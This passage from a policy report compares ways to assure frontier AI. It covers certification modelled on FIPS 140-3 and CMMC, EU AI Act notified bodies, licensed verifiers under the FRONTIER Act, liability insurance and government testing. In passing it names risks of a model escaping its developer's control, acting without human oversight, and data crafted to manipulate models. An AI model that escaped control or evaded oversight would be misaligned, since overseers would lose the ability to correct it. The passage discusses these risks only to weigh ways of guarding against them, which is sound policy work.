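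The Secretary must build the framework as an extension of existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defense contractors protect sensitive information. But on July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the phase of CMMC that was to begin on November 10 (Department of War, 2026). *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that contractors must still assess themselves but, for now, do not need the planned third-party certifications.

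The department then asked contractors for their views and received over 1,100 responses. More than half supported the pause, and the main complaint was the burden on smaller businesses, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also wanted to rely less on assessments from a single point in time. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

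The complaint about cost is weaker for frontier AI, where the companies are few and rich. But a government that requires certificates for what it buys can drop the requirement when its suppliers object, as the Pentagon did four months before its requirement was due to take effect.

### Europe's outside assessors

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to apply product certification to AI. It requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before a company puts a high-risk system on the market. Sometimes a notified body must do the check. This is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved, and it must be competent, independent and free of conflicts of interest, as DATUREX's *Recital 126* (2024) quotes the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the amendments of July 2026, which leave the following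 arrangement:

| Type of AI | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies official European standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Other stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's law requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |
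| General-purpose models | No conformity assessment | August 2, 2025 |

Most stand-alone high-risk systems never need an outside assessor. The Act restricts the role of professional certifiers, at least in the first phase, on the grounds that they have limited experience with this kind of risk.

Where a notified body is involved, it examines the developer's quality system and technical documentation, has access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests. If all other reasonable means fail, it can demand access to the trained model, including its weights. It then issues the certificate itself, with no government review of each report, so the EU scheme lacks the central decision that the CMVP makes. The European Commission keeps a public list of assessors and what each may assess under DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* (2024). Developers enter most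 stand-alone high-risk systems in a separate EU database.

The Act treats frontier models differently. All developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's AI Office oversees these duties and can run its own evaluations. July's amendments expanded the Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but did not add a certificate. Europe's scheme is therefore a precedent for certifying particular uses of AI, but only a weak one for certifying frontier models.

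The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for products. The European Commission proposed a delay after consultations found that countries were late in designating assessors and technical standards were missing. By June 17, 2026, only 9 of the 27 member states had named both the authority that approves notified bodies and the one that polices the market, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that assessors that already certify products under other EU laws may cover the AI requirements for a transition period. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives January 28, 2028 as the date for notified bodies, eight weeks after the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

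The EU set its deadlines before it had standards or enough assessors, and then had to postpone them. A US purchasing rule that took effect before laboratories were ready would have the same problem.

### What a certificate could cover now

Security is the most promising subject for an early certificate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for facilities that could protect model weights against the most capable governments. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

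The draft uses FIPS 140-3 as a component. Where an encrypted link connects two facilities, the encryption devices must contain modules validated to at least level 3, and each link needs two devices in a row from different suppliers. The draft leaves open whether level 3 is enough against such attackers.

The draft standard as a whole builds on NIST's general catalog of security controls rather than on FIPS 140-3. It provides for no outside laboratory or government certificate. Instead, the company's own security chief or site manager certifies that the facility meets the physical requirements, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance. A program like the CMVP would supply an outside check.

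Some of the draft's requirements would suit laboratory testing well, such as a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. At a limit of 100,000 bytes per second, copying out a hypothetical model with a trillion two-byte weights (2 × 10^12 bytes) would take 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 230 days. A tester can try to send data faster than the limit and record whether the hardware stops it, without knowing anything about how the model behaves.

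The same approach would work for several other subjects:

| Subject | Possible requirement | Laboratory check |
|---|---|---|
| Control of code | Chips that hold the weights run only signed code | Load unsigned code and confirm that the chip rejects it |
| Logging | The system records every use, and operators cannot erase the record | Use the system, inspect the log, then try to delete an entry |
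| Documentation | The developer's test results come from the version on sale | Compare the tested files with the released ones |

Cihon and colleagues judged in 2021 that documentation of training data and model characteristics was probably the most mature area for certification, while methods for checking fairness, safety and security were still under development. They advised basing certificates on lasting governance criteria and updating the technical criteria as the technology changes. The SL5 draft suggests that security has since become easier to specify, at least for the hardware and buildings. The draft also requires companies to screen incoming data for material meant to manipulate their models, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available method does this reliably against a skilled attacker.

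None of these checks would show whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack or follows its operator's instructions. A laboratory can report what it tried on those questions and what happened, but it cannot give the kind of verdict that these checks allow. A certificate for weight security would not have settled the June dispute over Fable 5, which was about what users could get the model to do. Cihon and colleagues warn of certificates presented as covering ethics broadly that enforce only simple criteria, and a weight-security certificate titled "certified AI" would risk the same problem.

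## The case for licensed private verifiers who keep assessing the developer

A second group of reformers wants the government to state the result it requires instead of writing a list of tests for how a model behaves. The government would license private bodies to judge, year after year, whether a developer is achieving that result.

### Outcomes instead of test lists

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version of this idea "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of injuries per mile for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators, and every company in the industry must hire one. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and checks that its clients follow them, while the government oversees the regulators and can take away their licenses.

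Such a regulator has far more power than a CMVP laboratory, which applies requirements that other people wrote. Hadfield and Clark would give private regulators this power because they think that legislatures and agencies lack the specialized knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation does not make companies answer to the public. Competing for clients would also give private regulators a reason to invest in better and cheaper methods.

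In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed a voluntary variant called "private governance". The government would authorize and oversee private bodies, and a developer could choose to seek certification from one of them. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Because developers get this protection in exchange for some independence, the scheme needs no mandate, but a developer that does not fear lawsuits has little reason to join.

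Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporations, has worked with policymakers around the country to put a similar model into practice. It calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). Andrew Freedman, its chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so trying to write perfect rules and keep them fixed will fail. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

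That kind of accountability works much better for car crashes than for AI catastrophes, because crashes happen often enough to yield useful statistics. Suppose one verifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a better verifier's clients have a 0.1% chance. The first group would get through ten years without a catastrophe about 90% of the time (0.99^10), and the second about 99% of the time. The government would therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without catastrophes about which verifier was doing its job. Officials would have to judge verifiers on near misses, smaller incidents and the quality of their work, which requires some of the expertise that the government is assumed to lack.

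### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The most detailed US bill along these lines is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It makes one part of their earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

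The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties and those of the tiers above it in this table.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year |
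| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

The computing threshold is ten times the one at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Affiliates' revenue and spending count, so an AI laboratory inside a large company qualifies through its parent. But a developer must meet both financial thresholds, so one that had spent $20 billion on AI and earned only $1 billion would not need a verifier, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

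The Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, but it could only raise them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so the thresholds are likely to miss a growing number of dangerous models. The sponsors defend high thresholds on the grounds that tying coverage to large investments spares smaller companies from unnecessary federal red tape, according to a statement that Rep. Obernolte's office published with the bill.

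The yearly auditor, who needs no license, checks whether the company has followed its own plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. The licensed verifier judges whether the plan and everything the company does under it are good enough. Both go further than September's White House accord, which has no force of law.

### What counts as good enough

The verifier assesses only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The verifier does not cover harms such as bias in a hiring model or bad medical advice from a chatbot.

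The developer must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Both sides of the comparison depend on probability and magnitude. In the simplest reading, a model passes if

*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause. Take a model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a possible catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the probability at 1% gets an expected loss of $100 billion and passes the model. A verifier who puts it at 3% gets $300 billion and fails it. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of three, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

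The formula also allows a more useful model to carry more risk. That is a defensible way to make policy, but a CMVP laboratory never has to weigh usefulness against risk. A module that fails a self-test does not get a certificate, however valuable its customers would find it.

### How a verifier gets and loses a license

Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to write licensing rules, under a new Under Secretary for AI Security. An applicant submits a plan that sets out:

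- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use;
- how it will prescribe corrective actions and check that the developer has carried them out;
- how its methods will keep up with changes in AI development;
- the qualifications of its staff, and any subcontractors.

The Under Secretary may grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular risks can advise on the decision.

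This reverses the CMVP's order, because the verifier designs the tests and the government then decides whether they are adequate. But the government is more involved than in Hadfield and Clark's arrangement. Commerce must also set minimum requirements for assessments and for the developers' own plans, and it could make those requirements so detailed that they amounted to a list of tests.

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license on any of several grounds, including a misleading plan, failure to follow the plan, loss of independence, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. A CMVP laboratory, by contrast, does not lose its accreditation when the published tests become outdated, because it is not responsible for the tests.

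The most unusual ground for revoking a verifier's license is that models it verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. This ground doesn't apply if the verifier can show that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure occurred because the developer ignored them. The exception gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing, but it may also encourage long lists of recommendations that protect the verifier and bury the important ones.

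Very large developers must retain a verifier starting one year after Commerce licenses the first one able to take a client. The bill thus avoids the EU's mistake of fixing dates before there are enough assessors, but a single verifier with capacity for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer. If Commerce and the developers each used all the time allowed, the first report could arrive about two years after the bill became law.

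### From access to an emergency order

Once a developer has hired a verifier, the regular cycle runs as follows:

1. On request, the developer gives the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The developer may impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report.
2. The verifier decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It sends the report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before officials see it. The report identifies weaknesses and recommends corrective actions.
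3. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do about them.
4. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
5. Within 30 days of the report, the developer sends Commerce the main findings and the verifier's opinion. By the same deadline it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website.

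The verifier must also report between these dates if an earlier finding no longer holds, and Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time. Unlike a purchasing rule, the assessment cycle also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

A developer that refuses access or fails to respond to a report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill has no such penalty for a developer that responds on time with a plan its verifier considers inadequate. Commerce's rules could make some corrective actions mandatory, and the developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. Otherwise, the only consequence the bill specifies is an unfavorable opinion that goes in the government's files and, with redactions, on the developer's website.

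The bill's stronger power applies only in emergencies. If a verifier concludes that a model's failings pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and can also do so without a referral. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can lead to ten years in prison.

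Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The criticism is sound, because a verifier could report serious weaknesses every six months for years and no one would have the power to act on them unless they threatened an immediate disaster.

The bill would also make these emergency powers the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic received a letter that gave no specifics of the security concern. Under the bill, the company would have been entitled to a description of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and a hearing. Officials might still have used export controls by giving a different reason. The bill's protections are also limited because, except on constitutional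 claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A provisional order could run for 45 days without that review, and the June restrictions lasted 18.

### Why there is no certificate

The FRONTIER Act does not require a developer to get a verifier's approval before releasing a model. The developer must publish a report on the model by the day of release, but nobody has to approve the report. A large developer also needs a current registration to develop or operate a frontier model, but the registration records only details such as its owners, addresses and contacts. A developer could therefore release a model over its verifier's objections, as long as the danger was not imminent.

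An agency choosing between two models would have no certificate numbers to compare. It could read the latest public report on each developer, but that report might be up to six months old and predate the model. This is a disadvantage for buyers compared with the CMVP.

Supporters of continuous assessment think a certificate would give false assurance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and users change their behavior. They also object to judging a model in isolation, because they think that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and a company's governance, and that a model can do harm without reaching a customer. A model may pass every test while its developer guards the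 weights poorly or overrules its safety team to meet a sales deadline.

The argument is a persuasive reason to assess the company, but it does not rule out a decision about each release. Banks are under continuous supervision and still need permission for certain transactions. The sponsors could have required the verifier's opinion before a major release and left the rest of the cycle as it is. That would have given verifiers more influence when developers most want to move quickly, but a slow or overcautious verifier would also have done much more harm.

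### The bill's prospects

The bill has not advanced beyond its introduction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records that the House referred the bill on July 23 to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Other AI bills have also made little progress. None of the 11 that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

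Any bill that the current Congress has not passed expires when the session ends in early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce theirs in a Congress that Democrats control. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. They add that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear, and that incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

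Two of the companies that would need a verifier have taken positions on outside assessment. OpenAI backed parts of the bill in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

Anthropic circulated its own draft to a few congressional offices in October. Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with Commerce and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The casualty and damage thresholds are close to those in the House bill, but Commerce would have to ask a federal court to block a model. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than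 they are under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would reconsider the risk thresholds and change the wording on state laws.

### State schemes and federal preemption

Several states have taken up independent verification on a smaller scale. Connecticut has a pilot, Virginia has a study, and New York legislators have a bill, S10373. A California bill, SB 813, failed. Its original version would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications that met the bodies' own standards. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, much as in Ball's proposal.

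The federal bill offers developers no such defense. It would give legal immunity to the verifier and bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, presents uniform national standards as one of its main attractions.

A state law that required developers to undergo verification would conflict with this ban. A voluntary scheme like SB 813 probably would not, because it rewards developers who take part without obliging them to. The ban also exempts requirements that states set for the AI systems their own governments buy. A large state could therefore refuse to buy any model without a verifier's certificate, and it would not need Congress to agree. The CMVP gets its force from the same kind of purchasing rule.

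### Grading the audit instead of the product

Two verifiers can both report finding no serious weakness even if one spent a week reading company documents and the other spent six months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
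| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the company's systems, processes and risks more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

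A higher AAL number would mean a deeper investigation of the developer, whereas a higher CMVP security level means stronger protection in the module. An AAL-4 audit could therefore conclude that a developer's safeguards were terrible. A developer whose AAL-2 audit found three problems might well be safer than one with a clean AAL-1 audit, because the AAL-2 auditor had looked harder.

A customer who is used to FIPS 140-3 could easily misread an "AAL-2 developer" as a safer one, and marketing departments would have an incentive to encourage the mistake. The CMVP does not grade the depth of an assessment, and its certificates do not show how much of the result rests on the vendor's own documents, though buyers of encryption could use that information too.

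*Frontier AI Auditing* lists many authors who work at organizations that already assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, or that insure AI risks. They would gain from a growing market for audits, although being listed does not mean that they endorse the whole paper. The paper acknowledges that the field has far to go. The level it recommends for general use now is no higher than the best current practice, and it calls for pilot projects and research to make the top two levels possible. It also recommends that governments put audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially in health and defense.

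The FRONTIER Act does not mention assurance levels, but the access it grants to staff and unredacted records would support an audit at about AAL-2. Commerce could include that level in its minimum requirements. It could not require a higher level for now, so a verifier could not rule out that a determined developer had deceived it. The verifier's lead assessor would still have to certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material.

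## The case for insurance and direct government testing instead of certificates

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could lose its license for bad work, but it would not have to pay for the damage if a model it approved caused a disaster. Some critics would rather rely on insurers, who would have to pay. Others want government officials to test the most dangerous capabilities themselves, without issuing a certificate.

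### Insurers in the verifier's place

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that developers who choose and pay their verifiers will come to favor lenient ones. Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays victims when the developer is legally responsible for their losses. An insurer has a financial reason to assess the risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the client if it overestimates it.

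The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires officials to judge whether a model is safe. Policing private verifiers does require that judgment, and Weil points out that a government able to police them well would have much less need for them.

Insurers could hire outside specialists to do the testing. Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. This precedent supports certification at least as well as it supports insurance, since the insurers responded to a dangerous new technology by backing a testing laboratory.

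### How a premium would act on a developer

The insurer would base its premium on what it can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, safety evaluation results, and how widely the developer offers the model. It would charge more when it has little evidence, so a developer could lower its premium by making its model easier to evaluate.

Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million, and the insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. Its expected claims are 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million a year. Costs, profit and a margin for uncertainty might bring the premium to $30 million. If better safeguards halved the risk and the insurer cut the premium in proportion, the developer would save $15 million a year on insurance, and it would save money overall if the safeguards cost less than that each year.

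A $30 million premium is 6% of the policy limit, the low end of the roughly 6% to 10% that Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects insurers to charge, based on conversations with people in the industry. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from a mandate. A saving of $15 million is tiny for a company that has spent $10 billion on AI, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for needing a verifier, so few developers would delay a major release for it.

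Insurers would have more influence through the conditions they attach to coverage. They could require particular precautions, monitor the developer during the policy, and reassess the risk after a major change such as a new frontier training run. If the law made coverage compulsory, an insurer could stop a developer from operating by withdrawing it. Weil accepts that some companies would have to slow down or change direction because they could not afford the premium. But this would give private insurers something close to a licensing power, and a developer that every insurer refused would have no obvious right to a hearing.

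### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have their own money at stake, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that they did little to reduce their clients' overall exposure to attacks. Most companies did not have to report incidents, so insurers lacked data. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

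Insurers also had trouble telling careful clients from careless ones. Their long questionnaires did not show how a company had actually set up its defenses, and many insurers avoided closer inspection for fear of annoying clients. Most premiums were based on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. After an attack, insurers often brought in lawyers early to shield information from later lawsuits, which reduced liability but did not improve anyone's security.

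This is a serious problem for Weil's proposal because developers would choose their insurers too. A strict insurer could lose business to a lax one for years before the lax one had to pay a large claim.

Trout replies that even crude pricing discourages risky activity, because developers pay more when they deploy their models more widely. Trout also finds that cyber insurers priced their total risk fairly well. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. That figure shows that the insurers protected themselves, but it is little evidence of whether their clients became more secure.

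Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. It can afford this work because it has few clients and very large policies, as an insurer of frontier AI would. It also has a monopoly on some of the coverage the law requires, so a plant cannot switch to a less demanding competitor. Trout therefore wants a single specialized insurer for frontier AI, preferably a mutual, which the developers would own together. This would remove the pressure to be lenient, along with the competition that Weil expects to keep prices accurate.

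Trout contrasts two ways to write an insurance requirement:

| | Weak requirement | Stronger requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
| Coverage | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for dangers such as biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
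| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no subsidiary that covers just its parent |

Without the rule on subsidiaries, the largest technology companies would insure themselves, and no outsider would have money at stake.

### Losses too large or too rare

Trout expects insurers to stop offering coverage much beyond $500 million, a quarter of the amount in the stronger requirement. Developers already have trouble buying enough. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI could not get as much coverage as its potential lawsuits might require. According to Sellers's *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

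Even a $2 billion policy would barely register the worst dangers. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion:

- The insurer's expected loss is 0.001 × $2 billion, or $2 million a year.
- Society's expected loss is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year.

The insurer's estimate of its own losses would reflect only 0.2% of the expected harm. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but would save the insurer just $1 million. The developer could lose everything it owns in such a catastrophe, with or without insurance.

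Trout reviews how insurers have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and finds that they handle recognized dangers fairly well, even when they cannot measure them precisely, but do badly with dangers they have not considered. Few insurers had priced in an attack like that of September 11, 2001, and affordable terrorism coverage then disappeared until the government stepped in. Because catastrophes are rare, an insurer that ignored AI catastrophes altogether could also look well run for decades, just as a few years without an incident are little evidence of a private verifier's quality.

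Weil concedes that insurance alone cannot handle the most extreme risks, and suggests several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage if one of them caused a catastrophe, as nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. The government could share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. Courts could also make a developer whose model caused a small accident pay punitive damages for the disaster it nearly caused. Trout (2024) instead proposes a government insurance program with a risk-based fee for each training run.

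The near-miss damages and the training fee both require someone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would also struggle to do. Weil's better answer is that many precautions reduce both small and large losses. Tighter security against theft of the weights, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents would all reduce ordinary claims as well as the chance of a disaster. This argument is convincing for a model that escapes its developer's control, because smaller escapes come first and cost money, but less so for biological weapons, where there may be no small claims to learn from.

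### Testing by the government itself

Weil wants targeted public oversight of the dangers that insurers cannot price. Officials could provide it by testing systems themselves, and Stein, Gandhi and colleagues make the fullest argument for such testing in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They compared auditing in nine high-risk industries and found that public bodies do more of it themselves under four conditions: the information is sensitive, checking a company's claims is costly, the risks are uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it, while in radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under official oversight.

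Frontier AI meets all four conditions, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that let the tester examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They did not measure whether public auditing works better. Their comparison shows how governments tend to oversee dangerous industries, which is weaker evidence for public auditing than a record of fewer accidents would be.

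The clearest reason to have government officials test AI models is that some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's instructions for a nuclear weapon would work, a tester must know which details are correct, and governments classify those details. The same is true of hacking methods that intelligence agencies know but the public does not. Private employees can hold security clearances, so a private laboratory could do some of this work, but each additional laboratory gives more people access to the government's secrets and the developer's. The US government divides responsibility for encryption similarly, with the CMVP covering modules for unclassified data and the NSA deciding which equipment may protect classified data.

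Officials who test without certifying can change a test as soon as they learn of a new threat, without first revising a public standard. An agency that has certified a model, by contrast, may be slow to admit that it missed something.

Direct government testing would need many more people than a certificate office. Stein and colleagues' rough first estimate is that public bodies in the US or EU might need hundreds of employees for it, as in nuclear safety. CAISI already does some testing of this kind under agreements with developers.

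### The cost of secret results

The White House has kept even its testing framework secret. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the documents. On October 30, 2026, the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from release. They include the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

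When results stay secret too, buyers cannot use them to choose between models, and outside researchers cannot find mistakes in the tests. Insurers would also lose information they badly need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the market's most basic failure is that insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. If the best evidence about a model's dangers is classified, its insurer has to set a price without it. Insurance therefore works poorly alongside secret government testing, even though critics of certificates may favor both.

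Much of this secrecy is avoidable. The CMVP keeps a vendor's design documents confidential but still publishes the result. A government tester could likewise publish which version of a model it tested, when, and for what kinds of danger, while keeping the questions and detailed answers secret.

### Certificates and false confidence

Critics also worry that buyers who see a certificate will stop asking questions. A certificate is narrow in scope, but a busy purchasing officer may assume it covers much more. Even the Canadian government's guidance overstates what validation guarantees. Officers also have less incentive to look further because they are hard to blame if a certified product fails.

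Whether a certificate does harm this way depends on how good the buyers' own checks were. Suppose certification catches 50% of serious flaws, and that buyers' checks catch a separate share, independently of the certificate:

| Buyers' own checks catch | Flaws missed with no certificate | Certificate, and buyers keep checking | Certificate, and buyers stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
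| 70% | 30% | 15% | 50% |

Buyers whose own checks are weak are better off with the certificate even if they stop checking altogether, while those with strong checks benefit only if they keep checking. Most buyers of AI models probably have weak checks, because few agencies have staff who can test a frontier model. That is the best reason to have a minimum standard for government purchases, provided that the certificate clearly describes what the laboratory tested and that large, expert buyers such as the Pentagon continue to do their own tests.

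Weil's account of Underwriters Laboratories also supports such a minimum. Manufacturers now pay for the laboratory's tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want the tests to be rigorous. An agency that uses a model to handle its own records has a similar incentive. But a purchasing rule does little for the victims when someone else uses the model to carry out a cyberattack, because they aren't the buyers. Compulsory insurance would at least give them a source of compensation.

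### Common ground with supporters of certification

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Weil thinks the FRONTIER Act already has most of what the insurance model needs and could be amended to connect verification to coverage. But the amendment would have to change the bill's incentives considerably, because the bill gives verifiers legal immunity and Weil wants insurers to be liable for false assessments. Supporters of private verification share some of the concern about who hires the tester. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticizes an OpenAI proposal because developers would hire their own auditors without government licensing or safeguards against conflicts of interest.

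Stein and colleagues would leave audits of security and company governance largely to private firms under public oversight. Security is also where laboratory certificates are most practical now, so officials could test models for weapons knowledge while accredited laboratories checked how well developers protect their model weights.

Insurers need somebody's assessment to work from. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company helps fund AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits of AI developers, and Fortune (2026) reports that insurers could push developers into such audits. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bonds that would spread the cost of an AI catastrophe among investors, with safer developers paying less. Setting those payments would require a standardized, independent assessment of each developer's safety practices.

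## What cryptographic validation has caught and what it has missed

An insurer or purchasing officer who relies on a laboratory's report needs to know how often laboratories find real problems. NIST has published figures on the flaws that laboratories found in encryption products before certification. Researchers and vendors have also found serious flaws in products that had already passed, and the causes vary considerably.

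### What the laboratories caught

NIST tested encryption algorithms before it tested whole modules. According to *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST*, products often failed even though they used strong encryption, so the agency decided that standards for the algorithms were not enough.

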